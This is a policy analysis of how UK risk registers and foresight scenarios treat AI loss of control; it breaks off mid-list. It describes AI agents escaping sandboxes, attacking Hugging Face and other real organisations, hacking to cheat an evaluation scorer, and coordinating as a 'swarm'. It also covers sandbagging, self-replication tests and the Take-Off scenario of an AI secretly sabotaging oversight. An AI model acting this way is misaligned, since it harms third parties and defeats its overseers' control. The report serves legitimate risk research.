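McLean, the government's most senior scientist, also told the hearing that the government had published its "risk register" for large language models at the same time as the other two papers. She thought it came from the resilience arm of the National Security Council. She was apparently referring to Annex B, which lists dangers and gives a rough sense of their likelihood. She later corrected this in a footnote, saying that the document was a pre-summit publication, not a register from that body, and that DSIT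 planned to publish an AI risk register in 2024.

### Claims that have gone out of date

The "rule out" sentence has aged well because it depends on what nobody had yet shown, but many of the descriptions of AI around it are out of date. The government's page for *Frontier AI* (2023) lists only one update since publication, in April 2025, which added a longer report on the 2030 scenarios. The papers now carry a 2025 date, but they describe AI as it was in 2023.

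The UK government's 2023 discussion paper described AI agents that struggled with most tasks, often got stuck in loops and could not correct their own mistakes. Similarly, the summary of the summit's loss-of-control session called AI systems "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning towards a goal and could do little in the real world. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People may still be able to control them, but officials can no longer cite incompetence as the reason.

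The assessments of mathematics and science are just as dated. The UK government's Annex A cites a result that put GPT-4 in the bottom 20% on a school mathematics competition. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. DSIT wrote in 2023 that studies had not yet established whether models helped with dangerous biology and chemistry more than a web search did. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols.

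The UK government's Annex B forecast that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. That date has passed, so the forecast is not a guide to what AI can do now. The paper also describes experiments in finding software vulnerabilities as immature, which is no longer true.

DSIT's statement that no AI system could persist, replicate and adapt by itself online is the most relevant to loss of control, and it needs more careful interpretation. AI systems have become much better at many of the individual steps, such as writing code and using other computers. But completing those steps in a test is easier than surviving on the internet while people try to shut the system down, so the 2023 condition about countermeasures still applies.

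Most of these outdated claims were reassuring. Some of the experts who called an existential threat highly unlikely in 2023 may have been thinking of how weak AI systems were at the time, while others may have doubted that AI would ever develop its own goals or avoid being switched off. The Government Office for Science did not record how many held each view, so readers cannot tell from its paper how far these experts would have changed their minds.

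## Which national risk registers include the scenario

The UK government has published three editions of its National Risk Register (NRR) since 2023, and none has a separate entry for an AI system that escapes human control. Ministers say that an unpublished register held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) does include such scenarios.

Of the three omissions, the one in the 2026 edition is more informative than the one in the 2023 edition. Officials finished the assessment behind the 2023 edition before most people had heard of ChatGPT. By the time they published the 2026 edition, an MP had asked them directly whether they would add loss of control.

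### The 2023 and 2025 editions

The 2023 register came out in August, two months before the government's papers on frontier AI. None of its 89 risks, which are grouped into nine themes, is about AI, although Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI bring "opportunities, but also a number of risks". Two entries cover technological failure in the financial system, one at a major retail bank and the other in the infrastructure that markets depend on. The entry most like an AI system escaping is the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, in which the people studying a hazard fail to contain it.

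Officials treated AI as a chronic risk instead. The trade magazine Professional Security noted that the 2023 register mentioned "AI systems and capabilities" as a chronic risk the government had already identified, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. The magazine thought it a shame that officials had not updated these risks, given their seriousness. The government was still designing a method for assessing them and did not publish its assessment until July 2025, almost two years after the register.

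The omission of loss of control from the 2023 register is weak evidence of what officials thought about it. They completed the underlying National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) in autumn 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. Few departments would have been thinking about autonomous AI systems when they proposed risks for the assessment.

The January 2025 edition has the same 89 risks. The UK government listed eleven significant changes, none of which concerned AI. For example, officials raised the likelihood of disruption to oil trade routes and the impact of an African swine fever outbreak, both from 2 to 3. But the edition contained only the first updates since officials began revising the NSRA continuously, so they may not have got to AI yet.

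There may also have been a later version of the 2025 register. In a written answer from December, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Narayan (2025) told Parliament that the government had published the most recent version in August. A Cabinet Office minister later said that the 2025 register refers to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, the same classification officials used in 2023.

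### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The AI entry in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 has no scenario in which an AI system escapes control. The register also leaves this scenario out, and the analysis was the obvious place to include it. The four-page entry concentrates on frontier AI, the same systems that the government's 2023 papers discussed.

The entry comes closest to loss of control in its definition of the risk, which lists the challenges of rapid progress as "outpacing safety measures, misuse, and potential disruptions to society and the economy". The first of these could include loss of control, but the entry does not describe what would happen if AI outpaced safety measures. It also covers biased decisions, data poisoning (corrupting the data an AI system learns from), privacy, copyright, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses, a smaller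 tax base and energy use. Looking further ahead, officials were uncertain about employment and a possible arms race between countries, which worried them because it would make it harder to agree on how to manage the *misuse* of AI.

Passive loss of control is also missing. Officials mentioned that AI might make some jobs less skilled, but did not consider what happens when an organisation can no longer check or reverse the decisions of the systems it uses. A separate entry on the dominance of large technology companies is a little closer to the single point of failure, one of the 2023 pathways to catastrophe. In that entry, officials wrote that these companies' wealth helps them develop AI models and so "concentrates AI risk".

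The entry ends with a diagram of how AI might affect seven other risks:

| Connected risk | How AI contributes |
|---|---|
| Organised crime | Gangs use AI to become more effective and harder to detect |
| Fraud | Criminals automate it or make it more convincing |
| Disinformation | People create more believable falsehoods |
| Cyber attack | Attackers carry out more sophisticated operations |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Someone uses frontier AI to design a bioweapon |
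| Harm to vulnerable people | Biased data and job losses increase inequality |
| Dominance of technology companies | Owning frontier AI gives them more power |

In the first five, a person uses AI as a tool. Only two of the seven connected risks are acute, the cyber attack and the weapons attack, and both are malicious. Owners of acute risks refer to the *Chronic Risks Analysis* when they consider how AI could worsen their emergencies, but its AI entry does not mention, for example, an AI agent causing a power failure by accident. Officials did call the connections examples, so owners can consider others.

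The Government Office for Science worked on the analysis and knew about the missing scenario, since it had described the misalignment pathway in its Annex A two years earlier. The AI entry cites Annex A, but only as a source for the kinds of task AI can perform, such as passing exams and making images.

A low probability cannot explain the omission either, because officials did not estimate probabilities for chronic risks. They also advise organisations that want to run similar exercises to hold a session "where nothing is rejected as too improbable". They gave no reason for the omission, but they may have wanted to limit the entry to harms already visible, or have found the evidence on loss of control too weak. They could add the scenario to the new edition, which the government plans to publish before the end of the current Parliament.

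### The 2026 register

The 2026 edition is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because officials added several risks and said that technology was one reason for doing so. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), a press release from the day of publication, there are seven new risks. The release and the government's guide to the register name eight additions between them, so one of these may be a revision of an older entry:

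- interference in the democratic process
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on police systems
- disruption to data infrastructure that is not a cyber attack
- digital resilience failure, meaning a widespread IT outage
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

None of these is an AI system escaping control. The 2025 edition had 89 risks, and officials added seven and removed one (disruption to Russian gas supplies), which matches the UK government's count of 95 in the new edition. An existing entry may still mention such a system as one cause of an emergency.

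AI appears mainly as something that helps attackers. In the guide, officials wrote that AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and "lower the barrier for entry". Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, said that AI gives criminals new ways to attack. The government's progress report on its resilience plan, published the same day, discusses cyber attacks, deepfakes, jobs and social trust. None of these statements about AI mentions systems acting against everyone's wishes.

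Some of the new entries would still be useful in a loss-of-control emergency. In the water scenario, malware makes a water company lose "visibility and control of its systems", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The company's engineers would have to do much of the same work if an AI agent had caused this by mistake. But the official scenario assumes a human attacker, and officials' estimate of its likelihood, 5–25% over two years, depends partly on what attackers intend.

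A digital resilience failure can happen without an attacker. It could shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control and the financial system. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts its likelihood between 1% and more than 25%, and its impact between moderate and catastrophic. These wide ranges show that officials will publish an entry even when they are very unsure how to score it, although in this case they had a recent example to work from, the global IT outage of July 2024.

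### What the Cabinet Office told Parliament

On 20 February 2026, an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether it would include AI loss-of-control scenarios in the next edition of the register. Dan Jarvis, a minister in the department, replied five days later without saying yes or no. He wrote that officials keep all the register's risks under review so that they are "the most appropriate scenarios" for emergency planning. He also cited the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which incorporates "the challenges posed by artificial intelligence", and DSIT's AI risk register, which covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" and, he said, includes loss-of-control scenarios.

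The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not include loss of control, though a reader could easily take the statement above to mean that both documents do. Of the two, only the DSIT register could include it, and outsiders cannot read that register.

Jarvis did not explain why AI's status as a chronic risk should keep a sudden AI emergency out of the NRR. For other risks, the government puts the long-term trend in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and the emergencies it can produce in the NRR. The analysis covers terrorism, cyber threats, animal diseases and plant pests, while the NRR has entries for terrorist attacks, cyber attacks, foot and mouth disease and the plant bacterium *Xylella*. Disinformation is also a chronic risk, and the NRR's new entry on democratic interference includes "deterioration of the online information space" as one form that interference could take.

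AI risks could be divided in the same way. Growing dependence on AI agents would be chronic, while an agent that spreads through a cloud provider's network and resists removal would be acute, because it has a beginning and needs an emergency response. Classifying AI as a chronic risk does not by itself justify leaving out the acute scenario, though officials may have had good reasons to do so, including doubts about the evidence or about how the public would react.

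### What is known about DSIT's AI risk register

DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to identify, assess and prepare for AI risks. One of the team's main jobs is to maintain the AI risk register, which it introduced the same year. In February 2024, Saqib Bhatti, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament that the team also identifies which parts of government should be responsible for each risk. The House of Lords Library says the team works with the AI Security Institute (AISI) to reduce AI risks, including loss of control.

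The government originally intended to publish the register. When an MP asked how many risks it contained, DSIT gave no number but said that publication would begin in spring 2024, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. A new government was elected that July. In September, Feryal Clark, one of its ministers, said the register helped officials track risks and reduce their likelihood and impact, but she did not mention publication. In December, Lord Vallance said only that the government was considering how best to engage the public on AI risks.

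These answers show that the register exists and contains individual risks, and that a team looks for people to own them. They do not show what the scenarios are or when DSIT added loss of control, since none of the 2024 answers mentions it. An entry about a chatbot that ignores an instruction and an entry about a self-copying agent that nobody can shut down would both fit Jarvis's description. DSIT's written answer of 5 March, eight days after Jarvis's, did not define the term.

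### What follows from keeping the scenario there

As a result, most of the people who would deal with an emergency have no official scenario to prepare for. The government shares the classified NSRA with local resilience forums, which bring together police, fire, health and other services in each area. There are 38 in England, and they use national assessments to help decide what to plan for. The NRR is for a wider audience, including the businesses that run power, water and transport. Ministers have not said that either group can see DSIT's AI risk register.

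Suppose an AI agent that manages hospital appointments starts deleting records across several regions and restores itself whenever staff remove it. The NRR already includes a cyber attack on the health system, and hospitals could use their plans for that to move to paper records and postpone operations. Those plans would help less with stopping the agent. Someone would have to find its copies, decide whether to cut off the cloud services it runs on, and judge whether doing so would harm more patients than leaving it running. Adding such a scenario to the register would give hospitals and cloud companies a reason to settle these questions beforehand.

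The UK's general plans for consequences common to many emergencies would work well for the postponed operations. But the Cabinet Office warned in October 2026 that a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than those governments are designed to handle, and that responding would require new expertise. If that is right, general plans cover only part of the problem.

Secrecy also makes the government's judgement hard to check. Independent experts review each NSRA risk, and when the government publishes the result, outsiders can dispute the scenario or its score. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible for the 2025 register, gave this as a reason for publishing it. DSIT may well have had outside experts examine its AI scenarios, but nobody outside government can tell whether it considers loss of control more or less likely than a pandemic, or over what period. Nor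 do outsiders know which department owns the risk. If loss of control were in the NSRA and DSIT owned it, it would go regularly to the department's senior managers and then to an audit and risk committee.

The government can still prepare for a risk it leaves out of the NRR. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents went beyond their tasks, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not mention the NRR in the statement. The Cabinet Office's crisis staff also monitor new risks outside the formal assessment and can ask departments to draw up plans. The NRR is therefore a better measure of what the government has asked others to prepare for than of how much effort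 the government itself is making.

### The record outside the UK

The UK's omission may not be typical. Other governments may distinguish emergencies from long-term trends differently, or may not publish comparable documents.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives the United States a different approach from a national register. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers that could seriously harm civilisation worldwide, and the research organisation RAND wrote an assessment for the department. This kind of document can readily cover the most extreme AI scenarios, which the UK method removes during drafting, but is less suited to a contained event, such as an agent that disables one country's hospitals for a week.

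In the table, "unverified" means that the answer is not established either way, so those rows are evidence neither of inclusion nor of omission.

| Country | Document | Mentions AI? | Includes loss of control? | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | National Risk Register, 2023 | Yes | No entry | "opportunities, but also a number of risks" |
| UK | National Risk Register, 2025 | Yes, as a chronic risk | No entry | Not applicable |
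| UK | Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 | Yes, with its own entry | Not in the AI entry | "outpacing safety measures" is the closest |
| UK | National Risk Register, 2026 | Yes, in its official guide | No separate entry announced | AI can "lower the barrier for entry" to cyber attacks |
| UK | DSIT AI risk register, unpublished | Yes | Yes, according to Jarvis | Not public |
| United States | RAND's assessment for the homeland security department | Unverified | Unverified, as is any probability | Unverified |
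| Canada | National risk assessment | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Finland | National risk assessment | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Germany | National risk assessment | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Netherlands | National risk assessment | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| New Zealand | National risk assessment | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Norway | National risk assessment | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
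| Sweden | National risk assessment | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Switzerland | National risk assessment | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| China | Official AI safety framework | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |

China's framework for governing AI covers the risks of one technology, as DSIT's register does, whereas a national register such as the NRR has to rank AI alongside floods and pandemics. Even if China's framework did describe loss of control, it would not be a direct equivalent of the NRR, because a government can include the scenario in a document about AI without having decided that its emergency services should prepare for it.

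## Government foresight scenarios that describe loss of control

A foresight scenario is an official description of a possible future that planners use without assigning it a probability. Governments have described loss of control more freely in this format than in any other. In June 2026, the UK government published a scenario in which the world's leading AI system secretly resists human control while running critical systems. The government's National Risk Register (NRR), published a month later, has no separate entry for such a system.

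The two documents are consistent because a foresight scenario makes a much weaker claim than a register entry. The head of a Cabinet Office foresight team wrote in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* that "when my team faces uncertainty, we produce scenarios". A scenario about loss of control is therefore evidence that officials are unsure what will happen, not that they expect the scenario to occur.

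### How officials build a scenario

The Government Office for Science has produced two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. It published short versions of the first set in October 2023 in *Future risks of frontier AI*, a paper for the Bletchley summit. The full version, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, is dated January 2024, but the government did not release it until April 2025.

Staff began by using desk research and expert workshops to list 27 important uncertainties about AI, such as how controllable models would be. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each one, they drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes. At one end of the safety axis, safeguards keep pace with AI, and people use it in critical systems only where they trust those safeguards. At the other end, safeguards lag behind, but people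 use AI in some critical systems anyway because it is useful.

Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 possible futures. The office compared each pair of outcomes and removed combinations that did not fit together. Experts thought, for example, that heavy use of AI fitted best with safe systems, because people are more willing to use systems they consider safe. That left 13 futures, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The office then wrote a narrative for each, with scores from 1 to 5 on the axes.

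The experts only had to agree that a future could happen, and never had to estimate how likely it was. The vote also favoured futures that differed sharply from one another, which helps an extreme scenario be selected. For the register, by contrast, officials set aside highly unlikely extremes at the start.

The office left out new UK government policy so that departments could test their own ideas. It also excluded mostly favourable futures from the first set, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action. The 2023 scenarios therefore describe what might happen if the UK government did nothing new before 2030, an assumption the office called implausible.

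To stress-test a policy, officials work through each scenario and ask where the policy would fail. Suppose a department plans to test an AI agent thoroughly and then deploy it. The plan fails if the agent can recognise a test and behaves well only during it, so the department might decide to keep monitoring the agent after deployment. The department can find this weakness without knowing how likely such deception is.

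### Why the format allows more than a register does

A department that scores a risk has to choose one likelihood, but experts disagree widely about advanced AI. Experts consulted by the Government Office for Science in 2023 gave dates between 2025 and 2070 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and some said it would never arrive. The office's *Future risks of frontier AI* also warned that numerical forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress, and can miss what people might achieve by combining several AI systems. Scenario writers can avoid choosing one likelihood by writing a separate scenario for each view.

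The second set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), excludes likelihoods. The office argued that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, took a less absolute view in 2023, when she told the House of Lords that new evidence would settle some of the disagreement about AI. Her view is more convincing for loss of control, because researchers can test whether a model deceives its evaluators or resists shutdown, even if they cannot calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

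Scenario writers also do not need to find a department to take responsibility for the problem, and both sets of scenarios carry a notice or explanation that they are not government policy or predictions. In 2023, scenario writers also had the advantage of a longer time horizon, because 2030 was beyond the five-year period that the register uses for accidents. By June 2026 it was within that period, so distance alone no longer justifies leaving a 2030 scenario off the register.

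### The five scenarios of 2023

| Scenario | Capability | Safety | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Agents take data and computing power to finish their tasks |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | Systems mostly do what operators expect |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | The main problem is misuse by people |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 4 | Nobody can tell whether the leading system is under control |
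| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | Systems usually need close supervision |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents. A user sets a task, and the agents work out their own sub-goals, learn to use new software and sometimes pirate programs or hijack other people's computers. The agents are misaligned, but the scenario only partly describes loss of control, because people still choose the tasks and most users try to limit the side effects. It ends in 2030 with severe cyber attacks and terrorists using the agents to develop biological weapons, so the most serious danger it describes is misuse.

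Advanced AI on a Knife Edge is closer to active loss of control. A large company releases a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators suspect that it may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Some researchers fear that it could evade its guardrails, improve its own code and become a superintelligence. By then, businesses and households depend on it, and nobody knows how to pause its use while experts investigate.

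The scenario ends there. The Government Office for Science wrote that it had the most potential to end in catastrophe, but did not describe one. Some of the experts thought such a catastrophe was implausible by 2030, while others thought it was plausible enough to plan for. None of the 2023 scenarios contains a confirmed case of an AI system that nobody can stop.

### The five scenarios of 2026

The office worked on the new set with DSIT and AISI and published it on 15 June 2026. Officials from the Cabinet Office, the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, among others, took part in workshops. McLean wrote in the foreword that she wanted departments to use the scenarios as "a shared baseline" for thinking about AI.

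The method stayed the same, except that the office added job losses as a sixth critical uncertainty and renamed "safety" to "security". A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, with limited harm |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Rogue systems evade shutdown and cause service outages |
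| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended, after dangerous incidents led to better safeguards |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but people overrule them less and less |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 the best of them outperform human experts at almost every cognitive task. The United States and China are in an arms race. During training, the leading system picked up goals its developers never intended, including resisting human control. Officials and companies dismiss safety concerns because they fear falling behind, and they give the system significant control over critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but such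 incidents look isolated and each fix appears to work. People still sign off on major decisions, but they mostly approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

This scenario combines active and passive loss of control, and each makes the other worse. The system's deception gives people a reason to trust it, and their dependence gives it more opportunities to act on its own goals. In the scenario, no catastrophe has happened by 2030. In a section on the following decade, the Government Office for Science wrote that such systems could disrupt national infrastructure, use scientific knowledge to cause harm, or persuade powerful people to help them, and that "in the most extreme case, this could pose an existential threat".

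The Open Frontier scenario is less dramatic but more useful to an emergency planner. AI progress slows after 2028, and cheap models that anyone can download become almost as good as the best private ones. Operators occasionally lose control of an AI system because of misalignment, sabotage or a failure that spreads among several agents. Some of these systems then run vast numbers of copies, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Loss of control happens here at the lowest capability score in the set and does not require superintelligence. The resulting service outages are the kind of emergency that a risk register already covers.

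### How the official picture changed

The range of AI capabilities in the scenarios rose sharply between the two sets. In AI Disappoints, the least advanced of the 2023 scenarios, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks with several steps. Real systems passed that point years before 2030. The Government Office for Science cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, which measured the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. These grew from roughly four minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In Slow Burn, the new low-capability scenario, AI writes nearly all code.

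Officials replaced Knife Edge with Take-Off, which also absorbed parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI. Loss of control was only a suspicion in Knife Edge but is a premise of Take-Off, and the safety score fell from 4 to 1. Readers of Knife Edge know no more than the people in the story, so a department can use it to practise making decisions when test results may be misleading. Readers of Take-Off know that the system is deceiving everyone, which makes the scenario better for finding out which safeguards would fail but easier to dismiss as fiction.

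Neither set of scenarios depicts a catastrophe by 2030, but the language around them became stronger. In 2023, the office said there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. In 2026, one of its key findings was that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". It added that AI systems outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. The 2026 wording is still not a probability estimate, but the office no longer accompanied the warning with the experts' view that the existential threat was highly unlikely.

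The office also added an optimistic scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities. In it, safety research succeeds and allied countries agree on standards. The new set therefore covers both better and worse futures than the old one.

### Canada's "Rogue ASI" scenario

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a similar exercise in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people attended the workshop, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) contains CIGI's summary.

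The scenarios depend on three variables: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In the least advanced scenario, AI stalls at roughly today's level. In "Precarious Precipice", users can mostly control advanced AI, but people gradually lose their place in decision-making. In two scenarios, artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, remains under control. The main danger is war if several actors have it and global tyranny if only one does. In "Rogue ASI", one or more superintelligences are beyond anyone's control, and the stated implication is "existential risk to humanity".

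The Canadian scenarios separate loss of control from misuse more clearly than the UK's do. The UK's security score covers both, so a low score could mean that systems escape human control, that criminals use them successfully, or both. The Canadian set lets planners compare superintelligence under someone's control with superintelligence under no one's, and shows that good control removes one danger but leaves those of war and tyranny.

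The Canadian scenarios have limited official standing. The Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop, but the opinions in the report belong to its two authors, who note that it does not necessarily reflect the views of participants or their organisations. The scenarios came from a background paper that participants received beforehand, so the inclusion of rogue ASI does not show that officials found it credible, only that they agreed to discuss it. The report recommends that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, but this is not Canadian policy.

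### Whether scenarios change decisions

A sceptic could object that a scenario with no probability, owner or budget changes little. A minister who reads the Take-Off scenario does not learn whether to spend £1 million or £1 billion on preventing it, and no department has to answer for ignoring it. The Global Government Forum news article *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) described six exercises in the UK report as recommended actions for departments, but the office introduced them only as things that readers "can" do.

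Scenarios can also go out of date before they are of much use. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that has written its own AI scenarios, warns that rapid feedback loops in AI development complicate long-range planning. The UK's first set became public 15 months after its completion date, and the office replaced it 14 months later.

Some decisions have to be made before anyone can estimate how likely these scenarios are. A hospital trust that signs a ten-year contract for AI agents this year has to decide now whether to keep staff who can do the work without them. Keeping those staff would help if a rogue system caused an outage, as in Open Frontier, or if the government had to switch off a deceptive system, as in Take-Off. It would also help after an ordinary cyber attack. The Government Office for Science made a similar argument about Knife Edge, advising policymakers to ensure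 that developers design ways to recall and contain a model well before anyone needs them.

This reply works well for precautions that are cheap or useful in many futures, but less well for expensive ones that only help against loss of control, such as the ability to shut down large parts of the country's cloud computing. To justify those, officials would need at least a rough idea of how likely loss of control is, and a scenario doesn't provide one.

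There is little evidence that the scenarios have changed policy. McLean wrote in 2026 that departments had used the first set to stress-test policies, but named none that changed as a result. The office's one detailed example is from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three of the new scenarios, including Take-Off, to test its strategies. Its staff interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, and used the answers to refine the scenarios. The account does not describe any decision that followed.

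The health department also made loss of control less prominent. It left out Open Frontier, the scenario with rogue systems and service outages, because it wanted futures with more advanced AI. It also redefined the security uncertainty as "whether governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness". A health planner could answer that question without considering an AI system that does not stop when instructed to.

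Three months after the new scenarios came out, the government announced funding to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The scenarios may have helped make the case for this funding, but several real incidents had happened by then and are a simpler explanation.

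## Tests and incidents that officials cite as evidence

Until the summer of 2026, officials who took loss of control seriously relied mostly on laboratory tests and expert opinion. The tests showed AI systems improving at skills they would need to escape control, but gave little sign that the systems would use those skills unprompted. Then, within two weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents in their tests had targeted real organisations or people on the internet. These incidents are good evidence that AI agents sometimes overstep their instructions, but much weaker evidence that agents could cause a national emergency.

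### Laboratory evidence up to early 2026

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, said experts agreed that AI could not yet undermine human control, according to the House of Lords Library, although some systems had "begun to display rudimentary versions" of the abilities needed to do so. The experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. The Library also cited a later study in which researchers gave AI agents harmless goals in an imaginary company. Some of the agents resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information or disobeyed commands. Because the researchers deliberately put the agents under stress, the study shows that such behaviour can happen but does not measure how often it would.

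In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of some of these abilities in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests. One ability was self-replication, where an AI system copies itself onto other computers. AISI split this into smaller tasks, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

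A 60% success rate on these tasks does not mean a model had a 60% chance of escaping, because the tasks were simplified and a real system would have to complete a whole series of them without anyone noticing. A system with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. The models were also weakest at the last steps, copying themselves onto a new computer and staying there.

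AISI also tested for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test, hiding what it can do. Some models could do this on request. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for cases of models planning to sandbag without being asked. It found none, but warned that its methods could have missed some. It also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves.

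The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) found that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that some exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

### The five-month doubling

In his September 2026 statement to Parliament, Narayan cited an AISI finding that the length of cyber tasks AI models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The figure comes from AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gives it as 4.7 months.

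AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then calculated the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI now estimates that the length models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Its previous estimate of eight months implied less than threefold growth. Leaving out any single model changes the new estimate little, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

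Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above the trend, and AISI could no longer measure them properly. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. But the tasks covered only some of the skills needed for a real attack, and AISI said the results did not show how models would perform against defended systems.

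These tests measure how well a model can hack when told to, so they are most directly evidence about misuse. They also bear on loss of control because the barriers around an AI agent are software, and an agent that is good at finding flaws in other systems may also find flaws in those barriers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

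OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they improvised a message board. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the board that week and 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm".

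The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the problems had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the answer to any problem without solving it, but worried that the automatic scorer would detect the cheating. They most often joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. This was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

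Some of the agents called the attack unethical and left, and others objected to particular tactics. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board.

OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, during training. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff did not realise what the board was for, and erased it when they rebuilt the affected system. By 8 July the agents had a new one. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on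 20 July. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Anthropic's change of mind

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

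The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of its fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It had considered that this might be a real attack, then talked itself out of the idea.
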